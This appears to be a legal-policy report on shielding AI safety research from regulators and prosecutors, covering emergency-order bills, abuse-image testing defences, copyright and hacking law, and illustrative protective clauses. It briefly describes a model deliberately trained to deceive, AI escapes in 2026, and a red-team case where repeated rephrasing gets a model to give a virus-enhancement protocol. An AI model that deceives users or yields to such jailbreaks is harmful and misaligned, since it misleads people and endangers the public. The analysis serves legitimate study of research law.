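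Section 8 makes no exception for safety research. An order would also bind outsiders who knowingly work with the developer on the suspended activity. Independent evaluators testing the model when the order arrived might have to stop when the government most needed their results. The Secretary could let them continue, because an order can exclude particular people or purposes, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to do so.

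Section 8 would also bar all other federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless they follow this procedure. This unusually strong limit covers any action with that "purpose or effect", which combines the two tests that judges drew from the Berman Amendment in the TikTok cases. An action that violated the limit would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

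Officials could avoid the limit by basing a restriction on export control, or on a danger that is serious but years away, because it covers neither. It also protects only frontier developers, roughly those who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The June draft had confined that group to organizations with more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum, so a nonprofit that trained a model of that size would be subject to emergency orders and would also get the protection. The university group's small model wouldn't make it a frontier developer, but retraining a very large open-weight model might, since the original training could count, as under Sanders and Casar's bill.

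Section 8 neither authorizes nor forbids an order against a paper, so the limit on other officials would not help a researcher whom another agency had told not to publish.

The table applies the main texts to the university group. In each case, an agency tries to stop either the training run or the paper that reports it.

| Text | State agency bans the training | State agency bans the paper | Federal agency bans either | Status |
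|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's 2025 act | No civil penalty under the act before deployment | Free-speech clause adds little to the First Amendment | No protection | In force |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Agency must show a compelling interest | Little protection | No protection | In force |
| Cicero Institute's model bill | Agency needs express authority from the legislature | Same, if the rule is specifically about AI | No protection | Model only |
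| Great American AI Act draft, Section 121 | State rule has no effect for three years | Probably no protection | No protection | Draft that its authors have split up |
| FRONTIER Act | Permit rule probably barred, outright ban possibly allowed | No protection | Limits some emergency actions, but only for frontier developers | In House committee |

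## Which existing laws catch safety testing by accident, and how have they been changed?

AI safety testing can break laws written for other purposes, mainly bans on child sexual abuse images, the US copyright ban on breaking digital locks, and computer-access laws. In 2026 Britain gave ministers the power to protect approved testers from prosecution over abuse images. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety and bias research from the ban on breaking digital locks, and American researchers still depend largely on promises from prosecutors and companies.

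### Tests that create illegal images

The surest way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image and probably has a stored copy. British law prohibits such images even when they are AI-generated, and US law generally does too.

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that, as a result, developers can't identify when a safeguard fails or check that a repair worked. Offenders can still find these failures because they are breaking the law anyway.

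Testers can partly avoid the problem by testing for each capability separately. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a rule of thumb from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse. If a model can draw a child and a nude adult, Thorn assumes it can combine the two. This method shows what a model might be able to do, but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined user.

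Developers can't safely skip the test by cleaning their training data either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained after about 94% of the examples of a concept, such as images of children, were removed from its data. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that providing a model can expose researchers to criminal liability when users make abuse material with it. A careful researcher would want to test the model for this before publishing it, but the test could also be a crime.

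### Britain's authorized testers

Lord Hanson, the British Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government proposed an amendment to the bill in November 2025 to address this problem, and the testing clause is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

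Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defense to people the Secretary of State has authorized to test technology. The government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary would choose the testers. It mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Ministers can also authorize government staff.

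The regulations may allow ministers to:

- attach conditions to an authorization, either the same for everyone or specific to one tester
- change, suspend or withdraw an authorization
- enforce the conditions, if necessary through a new criminal offense punishable by a fine
- charge fees to recover the cost of running the system

Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on individual testers. The government also promised a group of experts who would design safeguards against leaks and support the testers' wellbeing.

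The defense can cover many offenses involving abuse images, extreme pornography and sexual deepfakes of adults. These include a new offense, not yet in force, of making or possessing an image generator designed for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offense has its own defenses for the intelligence agencies, for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and for people investigating or preventing crime, but none specifically for academic research. A university would be unwise to study one of these generators without authorization.

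Even an authorized researcher might not be allowed to build a model organism. The Act protects tests of whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or whether someone made the technology for that purpose. If a laboratory trained a generator to produce abuse images so that it could try out a new filter, it would already know what the generator could do, so its work might not count as such a test. The laboratory could argue that the defense extends to work done "in connection with" testing, but a cautious minister might want the regulations to settle the point first.

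Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. The defense is not available until ministers make them, and they do not appear to have done so by early December. A British laboratory that ran the test today would probably have no more protection than it had before the Act.

### American proposals for testing image generators

The United States had no federal protection for such tests when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas's law on possessing abuse images exempts adversarial testing, but that exemption can't protect a tester from federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorization to handle the material. Thorn's engineers therefore had to wait for authorized partners to tell them how their detection tools performed. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said Thorn would do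 more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. She suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors to keep offenders from posing as testers. That would exclude independent academics unless a company hired them. The Justice Department could act faster by promising in a letter not to prosecute, but a later administration could withdraw the letter.

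Grok, xAI's chatbot, then caused an international scandal by creating sexualized images of people without their consent. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. No federal safe harbor law appears to have followed.

Two Senate bills would protect related work. One would limit civil liability for developers who screen their training data for abuse images under a voluntary federal framework, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). It would not protect someone who made a new image during a test. The other, which reached the House in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse material for the police, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

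### Copyright's ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Matthew Green challenged, bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools for doing so. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so a law against pirating films can also stop someone from examining software. Congress foresaw some of this and wrote research protections into the section.

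The exception for **encryption research** lets people break the encryption on a copy they obtained lawfully, if the research requires it. They must first try in good faith to get permission, and they must not break any other law. A court also considers their training and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. Publishing the findings counts in their favor if they did so in a way reasonably likely to advance knowledge of encryption, and against them if it made piracy easier.

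The exception for **security testing** covers people who look for security flaws in a computer or network with authorization from its owner or operator. It does not protect an independent tester whom the company has refused to authorize.

Congress also provided that nothing in the section shall "enlarge or diminish" the rights of free speech or the press when people use electronics, telecommunications or computers. This provision adds little, because Congress couldn't have diminished a constitutional right anyway, as the appeals court remarked in *Corley*, the case about unlocking DVDs.

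### The paper that Felten's team withdrew

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to defeat several methods it might use to control copying. Most of the methods were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a music player could detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox removed the watermarks. They gave up their chance at a cash prize because claiming it would have meant keeping their techniques secret. Instead they wrote a paper for a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

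On April 9 a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten that presenting the paper could expose the team to legal action under the copyright act. The team withdrew the paper, and the association then said it had never intended to sue.

Felten's team wanted more than that assurance, so in June they asked a court to rule that they could publish the paper. They presented it at another conference in August, after the industry dropped its objection. In November the judge dismissed the case because he saw no live dispute.

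The research exceptions and the free speech clause were already in force when Felten received the letter. But a watermark hides a signal in music without scrambling it, so the exception for encryption research might not have applied. The free speech clause preserved whatever rights the team already had, but the team would have had to win a lawsuit to establish them.

The threat also came from a private association, which could have sent the same letter even if the act had barred every government agency from restricting publication. A statute that protects AI research only from regulators would leave the same gap wherever another law lets companies sue.

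### The 2024 request for AI research

In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, on advice from the Copyright Office, first granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which eventually covered Green's testing. HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security testers, campaigned for a broader exemption. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* points out that AI testers look not only for security flaws but also at whether a system is accurate, safe and free of discrimination, and that the existing exemption may not cover this work.

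The request for a Section 1201 exemption began in 2023 with a petition from Jonathan Weiss about bias in generative AI (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions*, 2023). Supporters expanded it to "trustworthiness" research, which included tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics argued that unclear law was discouraging good-faith research (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024).

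In October 2024, the Copyright Office refused to give AI researchers an exemption from section 1201. Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that section 1201 wasn't causing the researchers' difficulties. She attributed these to companies' control over their own platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, and thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with her recommendation.

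The US Copyright Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (Ritti, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, 2024). Suzy Wilson, an official, said the refusal of a proposed exemption for AI security research was not a judgment on the research itself (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

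Perlmutter was largely right about the cause, since an exemption from copyright law won't restore a researcher's account after a company suspends it. The refusal also had an upside for testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the Office's reasoning as confirming that common methods of testing AI don't by themselves break section 1201. For example, a tester who types awkward questions into a chatbot's ordinary web page isn't bypassing an access control.

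The gap is wider for researchers who need access to a product's internals. To study a commercial model inside a phone app, the university group might have to break the app's encryption. The security exemption could protect the group if it was looking for a security flaw, but probably not if it was testing whether the model lied to its users.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next triennial review of exemptions. It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider again, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has sorted them into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' first comments are due on December 7. Anyone who missed the August deadline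 will normally have to wait three years or ask Congress for an exemption.

### Computer-access law and terms of service

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has, and it also allows private lawsuits. Most companies' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material. Safety testers do these things on purpose, and for years researchers feared that breaking those terms could count as hacking.

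Courts have reduced that risk. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination using fake accounts would not commit a crime under the Act merely by violating the sites' terms. The next year the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason. A tester with a valid account is therefore fairly safe from a hacking charge. The risk grows if the company bans the tester and the tester then opens another account under a false name.

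In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department can change it at any time. It also may not cover tests for bias or deception, because those are not clearly about security.

Most AI testers are more likely to lose an account than to go to prison. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and other researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed established rules for reporting flaws. The researchers also asked companies to let independent reviewers decide who needed protection from suspension, so that a company couldn't cut off its critics. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a related policy brief, examined seven leading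 developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

Companies have since taken some steps to protect this research. OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard wording that any company can adopt to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and agree not to take legal action over it. Such promises are voluntary and cover only the company's own systems. Congress has not turned the proposal into a legal right.

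### Permission, exceptions and promises

| Design | Example | Who gets protection | Publication | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for named testers | Britain's section 111 | People a minister approves | Not mentioned | The minister, for any one tester |
| General exception in a statute | Copyright law's exception for encryption research | Anyone who meets the conditions | Can count for or against the researcher | Congress |
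| Temporary general exemption | Copyright exemption for security research | Anyone who meets the conditions | Papers need no exemption, but tools get none | The Librarian, by not renewing it |
| Prosecutors' promise | Justice Department policy of 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Not a separate protection | The department |
| Company's promise | HackerOne's standard wording | Researchers testing that company's systems | Depends on the company's rules for reporting flaws | The company |

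Permitting only named testers suits testing for abuse images, because the test creates something harmful and only a few organizations need to run it. It would work badly for testing chatbots for bias or deception, because thousands of people can do that safely and a minister could leave out a laboratory whose criticism they disliked. A general exception avoids this problem, but researchers have to judge for themselves whether they meet its conditions, and even those with lawyers may hold back their work, as Felten's team did when it withdrew its paper.

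The exception for encryption research helps publication the most, since under its text, publishing can at least count as part of good research. The temporary exemption is narrower and gives no defense for distributing a lock-breaking program, so a researcher who posts working code with a paper still takes a legal risk.

Publication is hardest to protect in Britain. The Act extends an existing ban on possessing guides to child abuse to cover guidance on making abuse images with AI. A paper listing the prompts that defeated a generator's safeguards might count as such guidance. An authorized tester could have a defense for keeping the list as part of the test, but colleagues elsewhere who downloaded the paper would not be authorized and would have to prove that they had a legitimate reason to possess it.

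## How can a protective clause be drafted, and how would it decide hard cases?

A protective clause works best when it plainly states what officials may not do, names the activities it covers, and lets researchers go to court before a ban takes effect. Such a clause easily settles whether an agency may suppress a paper, but it is much harder to apply to a company that uses its own models to build better ones.

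### Limit, rule of construction, exemption or defense

Killion notes that "may not" signals a prohibition in federal statutes. If Congress wrote that an agency "may not forbid anyone to train an AI model for research", officials would have little room to argue. An order forbidding such training would be unlawful even if officials were right that the experiment was risky.

A rule of construction is weaker because it only guides a judge's reading of the rest of the act. Congress has enacted many such rules, which Shobe (2022) studies at length in *Congressional Rules of Interpretation*, but a judge may find that a rule doesn't fit the dispute. In *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley*, the case about unlocking DVDs, the defendants argued that a sentence preserving copyright defenses, "including fair use", allowed people to break a DVD's encryption to make fair use of the film. The Second Circuit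 held that the sentence covered only what people did with the film afterwards, not breaking the encryption. An AI agency could similarly argue that a clause preserving the freedom to publish research covers only publication. The three university researchers could then write what they liked about their deceptive model, but the agency could still stop them from training it.

The *Corley* defendants also relied on the copyright act's free speech clause, which the court dismissed as "clearly precatory", meaning it expressed a wish without legal force. The clause also said that it did not "enlarge" free speech rights. This wording hurt the defendants because the court took it as a sign that Congress had not wanted to give speakers extra protection. Copying the First Amendment into an AI law would therefore add very little.

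How much an exemption protects depends on how broadly judges read it. Killion describes cases that took different approaches. In 2018, the Supreme Court gave exemptions from a wage law a "fair" reading rather than a narrow one. In 2013, it read an exception in a driver privacy law narrowly because a broad reading would have undermined the privacy the law was meant to protect. If Congress passed an act to prevent superintelligence and exempted "safety research", a judge could follow the 2013 case and exclude from the exemption any experiment that made a model more capable.

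Still, limiting regulators' authority is not enough. Sanders and Casar's bill would itself make it a crime to develop or possess certain systems, so a federal prosecutor could charge a researcher without any action by the new AI department. A bill like that needs both a limit on the regulators and an exemption from the criminal penalties. A defense is the least attractive option for researchers because they usually have to prove it after being charged.

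Congress could also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a research ban. It has done this to stop the Justice Department from obstructing state medical marijuana laws, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit let defendants use the spending restriction to challenge federal prosecutions. But Killion notes that courts presume a provision in a spending bill lasts only for that fiscal year. A laboratory planning a three-year project would have to rely on Congress to renew the provision.

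### Which people and which verbs?

A clause can protect listed institutions or listed activities. Naming universities, as New York's legislators first did, keeps the clause narrow but leaves out many safety researchers. A clause that protects anyone who does a listed activity covers those researchers, but it also covers the largest AI companies, which do more safety research than anyone else.

A protective clause should specify the protected acts as carefully as the protected people. "Study" could mean only reading about a model. The protected verbs should also match the verbs in the ban. If an act forbids people to develop, possess or fund a system, and the clause protects only "studying and testing", a prosecutor could still charge a university with possession and a foundation with funding.

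A second set of verbs describes what officials may not do. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows why these words matter. The case concerned tariffs that the President had imposed under his emergency powers. The emergency statute's nine verbs let him "regulate", "prevent" or "prohibit" imports, among other things, but the statute doesn't mention tariffs. Six justices held that it gave him no power to impose them. They considered a tariff different in kind from a prohibition, because a tariff raises revenue.

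A missing verb limited the President's power in that case, but it would narrow the protection in a protective clause. If Congress barred an agency only from "prohibiting" research, the agency could charge a $1 million fee for each training run and argue that a fee is not a prohibition. It could also require a license and take two years to issue it.

The word "indirectly" covers some of these evasions, as it did in the TikTok cases under the Berman Amendment. Adding "in purpose or effect" would avoid the disagreement among judges in those cases. But an effect test might cover too many rules, since a limit on electricity use in data centers also forces researchers to cancel experiments.

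Finally, the clause should state what the agency may still regulate. Courts try to give effect to every part of a statute, so if an act requires an agency to prevent catastrophes and also protects all research, judges will have to reconcile the two unless the drafter has already done so.

### Who may sue, and who has to prove what

A right can be useless if nobody can enforce it. Killion explains that courts rarely infer a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, even if the statute was written to benefit a particular group. The Administrative Procedure Act, which the TikTok plaintiffs used, provides a right to sue in many of these cases by letting people challenge federal agency actions. It also covers actions under later statutes, unless Congress exempts a program, as it did for export control.

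Even with a right to sue, a laboratory needs a real dispute. In 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the requirement that Americans have health insurance. Congress had reduced the penalty to zero, and the Court would not attribute the plaintiffs' insurance costs to a rule that nobody could enforce. An AI agency could similarly discourage experiments by publishing a notice that it considers them unlawful and never fining anyone. Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of a real dispute, but it could make the agency answer written questions about planned experiments within, say, 30 days. A researcher who was told no would then have a decision to challenge.

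The burden of proof matters because judges usually defer to an agency's findings of fact under the Administrative Procedure Act, even though they decide for themselves what a word such as "deployment" means. If an agency found that students had used an experimental model for coursework, it would therefore start with an advantage in court. A clause can remove that advantage by requiring the government to prove its case and the judge to find the facts independently.

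### What *Loper Bright* changes

The Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose after a federal agency required some Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute made three other groups pay for observers but didn't mention herring boats. Two appeals courts still accepted the agency's view that it could make them pay, relying on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told judges to accept any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute.

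When it overruled *Chevron*, the Supreme Court held that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find themselves. They should respect an agency's expertise but need not follow its reading. The Court thought deference least appropriate when an agency interprets the limits of its own power, and a protective clause sets such limits. If the clause protected "testing" and the agency read that to mean only tests on finished products, a judge would not have to defer to that reading.

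But Congress can still give agencies that discretion. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, and that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave the agency some flexibility. A clause that protected "research, as the Department defines it" would be much weaker than it looked, because a judge would ask only whether the definition stayed within the limits Congress had set and whether the agency had explained it sensibly.

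### What the major questions doctrine changes

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim an extraordinary power. The doctrine is less settled than *Loper Bright*. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes how the justices split three ways in the tariff case. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in that. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, and the other three justices dissented.

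The legal scholar Max Sarinsky counts the votes in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (2026). In his view, most justices would apply the doctrine, if at all, only when the claimed power meets three conditions:

- nobody has used the statute that way before
- the power would transform the agency's role
- the economic and political stakes are very large

He also concludes that most justices use the doctrine to find the best reading of a statute, not to tilt the case against the government.

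Suppose Congress told an agency to "promote the safe use of AI", and the agency relied on those words to halt every large training run. All three conditions would probably be met, and the agency would lose. If it relied on the same words to stop the university group from training one small model, the economic stakes would be trivial, so the group might have to rely on ordinary interpretation. The doctrine therefore protects the largest companies more than a small laboratory, which needs the clause more.

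Mark and Scher suggest that the President's emergency powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to the doctrine, but only three justices supported that part of his opinion. In any case, the doctrine is little help once Congress has clearly banned a broad activity such as "developing" a deceptive system.

### Later laws and other agencies

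A later Congress can repeal any protective clause, but a vague new law would not be enough. Killion explains that courts are reluctant to find a repeal that Congress did not announce. They will find one if the two laws can't both operate, or if the new law covers the whole subject and was clearly meant as a replacement. A later statute giving some department authority over "AI safety" could coexist with the clause, but one making it a crime to train a deceptive model for any purpose would override the clause wherever the two conflicted.

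Congress could try to make a clause on AI research harder to override by applying it to later federal statutes unless they explicitly exclude it, as it did with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. This rule would not bind a later Congress, which can override an earlier act even by implication, so its effect would be mainly political. A contributor to Notice & Comment argues that when judges demand clear wording, legislators have to consider the value they are about to sacrifice. Putting "notwithstanding the protection for scientific research" in a bill would at least attract attention.

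Other agencies are a more immediate problem, because a limit on a new AI department would not bind Commerce when it controls exports or the Department of Energy when it enforces nuclear secrecy. Adding "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might not be enough, since Killion reports that courts interpret the phrase differently depending on the context. Courts also hesitate to let a general statute override a specific one, even when the specific one is older, and the rules on nuclear secrets are very specific.

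The 1993 act, again a model, covers the whole federal government, lets people use it to sue or to defend themselves, and requires officials to show that a burden on religious exercise is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. An equivalent for AI research would cover every agency, but Congress would have to reconsider export control and nuclear secrecy, each of which has its own committees and defenders. A clause limited to the new act would be far easier to pass.

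### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any bill. "The Department" is an imaginary agency that the same act would create to regulate AI.

> **Illustration, first draft**
>
> (a) The Department may not directly or indirectly prohibit, license, delay, charge for or penalize:
>
> (1) studying, funding, building, training, possessing or testing AI systems for research; or
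>
> (2) discussing or publishing findings, methods or source code concerning AI.
>
> (b) Despite subsection (a), the Department may regulate deployment, which means giving others access to a working AI system or model weights, or using an AI system for purposes other than research.
>
> (c) Anyone threatened by a Department action may sue immediately. The Department must prove that the activity is deployment. The court shall find the facts itself and rule within 30 days.

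| Case | May the Department restrict it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a more efficient training method | No | "publishing findings, methods" |
| Training code without weights | No, with a possible exception for code that sets up a working system | "source code" |
| Open-weight release | Yes | "giving others access to … model weights" |
| Deliberately deceptive model kept in a laboratory | No, and it may not be able to require isolation either | "possessing or testing" |
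| Company's internal use of AI to do AI research | Probably not | "purposes other than research" |
| Report on how testers obtained a dangerous biological answer | No, even if the report prints the answer | "findings, methods" |

The **paper** is the easiest case. The Department couldn't order the university to withdraw it or make the conference wait for a security review. It also couldn't retaliate by refusing the university permission to release another model, since that would indirectly penalize the university for the paper. The university wouldn't have to argue about strict scrutiny, because the Department would have no power to restrict the paper.

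**Training code** without weights is nearly as easy a case, because a reader still has to find data and computers and run the training. A harder case is a script that, at a single command, downloads someone else's open-weight model, removes its safeguards and starts it running. The court in *Corley* distinguished code from blueprints and recipes because code can produce its result almost instantly, without anyone having to understand it. The Department would argue that posting the script gives others access to a working system. The researcher would answer that the public already had the model. The clause doesn't settle this argument, although the Department would have the burden of proof.

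An **open-weight release** counts as deployment, so the Department could require a safety test first or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Any restriction would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, to whatever extent it protects weights. The word "others" in this draft also covers a second laboratory that only wants to check the results, which is the same flaw as in Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft.

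The clause protects the university group's training, storage and testing of the **deceptive model**, but it protects too much. If, after the escapes of summer 2026, the Department fined a laboratory for testing a dangerous model on a computer connected to the internet, the laboratory could argue that the fine penalized testing, which the clause protects. A judge might distinguish between a ban on testing and a rule about how to test, but the draft doesn't require this.

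In a case of **internal use**, a company might run thousands of copies of its best model to write and test the training code for the next one. The Department could act only if the copies were working for "purposes other than research". The company would answer, accurately, that they were doing AI research, so the clause would protect some of the most powerful AI systems in the world while they did some of their most consequential work.

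In the biology case, testers ask a model how to make a virus more contagious. It refuses at first but gives them a correct laboratory protocol after they rephrase the question several times. They write a report containing their prompts, the model's answer and a biologist's assessment. Developers need the prompts to reproduce the failure and fix it. The draft clause protects both the prompts and the protocol, even though hardly anyone needs to read the protocol.

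Another fault is that the draft binds only the Department. If the act contained criminal penalties, the Justice Department could still use them, even over the paper.

### The redraft and its costs

> **Illustration, second draft**
>
> (a) No official may use this Act, directly or indirectly, to prohibit, license, delay, charge for or penalize:
>
> (1) studying, funding, building, training, possessing or testing AI systems for research; or
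>
> (2) discussing or publishing findings, methods or source code concerning AI, except instructions for making a mass-casualty weapon.
>
> (b) Despite subsection (a), the Department may:
>
> (1) regulate the release of AI systems or model weights, except between researchers;
>
> (2) regulate non-research use, and frontier developers' use of AI to develop AI; and
>
> (3) require containment of demonstrably dangerous systems.
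>
> (c) Anyone threatened with an action described in subsection (a) may sue immediately. The government must prove that an exception applies. The court shall find the facts itself and rule within 30 days.

The results for the paper and the training code stay the same, except that prosecutors are now bound too. The university group can share its weights with a second laboratory, and the Department can still regulate a public release. The Department can also require laboratories to isolate dangerous models, supervise the company's use of AI to build AI, and restrict the protocol in the biology report without restricting the prompts.

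Each repair has a drawback for researchers. An unfriendly agency could most easily abuse the power to require containment. It might demand a guarded building with its own power supply for any model that had ever given a deceptive answer in a test, and few universities could afford one. The word "demonstrably" at least requires the government to produce evidence. But much of that evidence would come from the laboratory's own tests, so the power would discourage testing, as Sanders and Casar's bill would.

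The weapons exception will produce disputes about whether a paper explains biology or gives instructions for a weapon. A paper explaining why one mutation makes a virus spread faster is ordinary virology, but it could also help someone make a weapon. The exception only removes the clause's extra protection. An official who wanted to stop the report would still need a power granted elsewhere in the act and would still be bound by the First Amendment. The exception also doesn't cover the prompts. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repair the model before the report appears. If anyone can download the weights, the prompts will keep working on every existing copy.

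The exception for sharing "between researchers" depends on who counts as a researcher. Requiring a university post would exclude many good evaluators, while accepting anyone who claims to be a researcher would let a company give its model weights to thousands of "research partners". A drafter might limit the number of recipients or require a written promise not to share the weights further.

The 30-day deadline leaves open whether an order stays in force while the judge considers it. Researchers would want every order suspended. Suspension makes sense for an order against a paper, but suspending an order to take a dangerous model offline could do real harm. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary agency procedure is too slow for AI, so they would probably object to any automatic suspension.

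### Internal deployment as the borderline case

The second draft's treatment of internal use depends on who is using AI and what they are building. "Frontier developer" would need a definition elsewhere in the act. A drafter could use the threshold in Hawley's US Senate bill, which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without a limit like this, the Department could regulate every graduate student who asks a chatbot to fix a training script, because that student is also using AI to develop AI. But the threshold would also prevent the Department from supervising a company that has found a way to build an equally capable model with less computing.

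Another possible dividing line is purpose, as in the first draft, but it fails because companies sincerely regard building a better model as research. A drafter could also ask whether people are studying the system or using it as a tool. The university group is clearly studying its deceptive model, and a model that writes code for its successor is clearly a tool. But a system can be both, as when a company runs 1,000 copies of a model to find out whether they cooperate honestly on a programming task, then keeps the program they wrote.

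A judge could look at what happens to the output. The exercise was a test if the company deletes the program after measuring the copies' behavior, but it was production work if the program goes into the next model, whatever else the company learned from the copies. Company records would usually show which happened, so this is easier to prove than the company's purpose. The company could still evade the rule by having an engineer rewrite the program by hand, although that would give up much of the advantage of using AI.

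None of these lines separates safety work from other work. A frontier company that used its models to design better lie detectors would come under the Department's supervision, as would one that used them to make the next model smarter. An exception for "safety research" would bring back the purpose test, and a company could describe a great deal of capability work as safety work. A better way to reduce the burden on safety research may be to weaken the Department's power, for example by letting it require reports and security measures for internal use but not forbid that use.

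Both drafts also leave open whether a company's main training run is "for research". A run meant to produce next year's commercial model looks like product development, but it also looks like an experiment, because the company will not know what the model can do until the run is over. Under either draft, the company would have a serious argument that the Department could not demand the advance approval that Mark and Scher favor.

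### The case for a precise list of banned acts

Some lawyers would object that these difficulties come from relying on words like "research". Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, makes a similar argument about bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI). She points out that if a law forbids "whatever could cause human extinction", nobody can prove a violation until it is too late to enforce the law. She also expects companies' lawyers to find the gray areas in any vague rule. She compares this to tax avoidance, in which multinationals stay within the letter of the law but avoid most of the tax it was meant to collect.

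She prefers the method of nuclear agreements, which use measurable limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Inspectors can check those numbers before anyone builds a weapon. She would also apply strict liability, so a developer who exceeded a limit would be liable regardless of intent. The EU's list of banned AI practices disappoints her because companies can still build the systems internally.

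The objection has some force against the illustrative clause, because the clause's protection depends on the words "for research", which a company's lawyers would have every reason to interpret broadly. A precise list of bans could also help researchers. If an act banned only five defined things, the university group could read the list and know whether its work was allowed, without having to prove its motives or hire a lawyer.

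Other lawyers answer that courts apply vague terms every day. Hernandez replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not a wrong decision about a system that could kill everyone. That is a good reason to want precision where a mistake would be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that precision is possible. Plutonium can be weighed, but there is no agreed unit for "systematic deception", one of the capabilities she suggests as a possible threshold. She offers it only as an illustration, but that threshold would cover the university group's small model, and under strict liability it wouldn't matter that the researchers had made the model deceptive to study deception.

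Even carefully drafted bans tend to need a vague word. The 1994 federal ban on large ammunition magazines set a clear limit of ten rounds, but it also covered magazines that someone could "readily" convert to hold more. Sanders and Casar have the same problem with systems that someone can "easily" modify. Without a word like that, people could make something just within the limit and modify it later to exceed it.

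A list works better when it names acts instead of capabilities. A judge can find out whether someone did something like "connecting a model to the internet during a test for hacking ability." Hawley's bill comes close to this because it combines a numerical threshold with a defined act, deploying without complying. It sets fines of at least $1 million a day. The university group could obey a list of acts and still run its experiment.

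A fixed list goes out of date. A list from 2020 would probably have left out using AI agents to train other AI models. Congress could amend the list every year, which is unlikely, or let the agency add to it. But an agency with that power could add "training a deceptive model", so Congress would still need a protective clause to limit what the agency could add.

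## Would protecting research weaken the control of dangerous AI?

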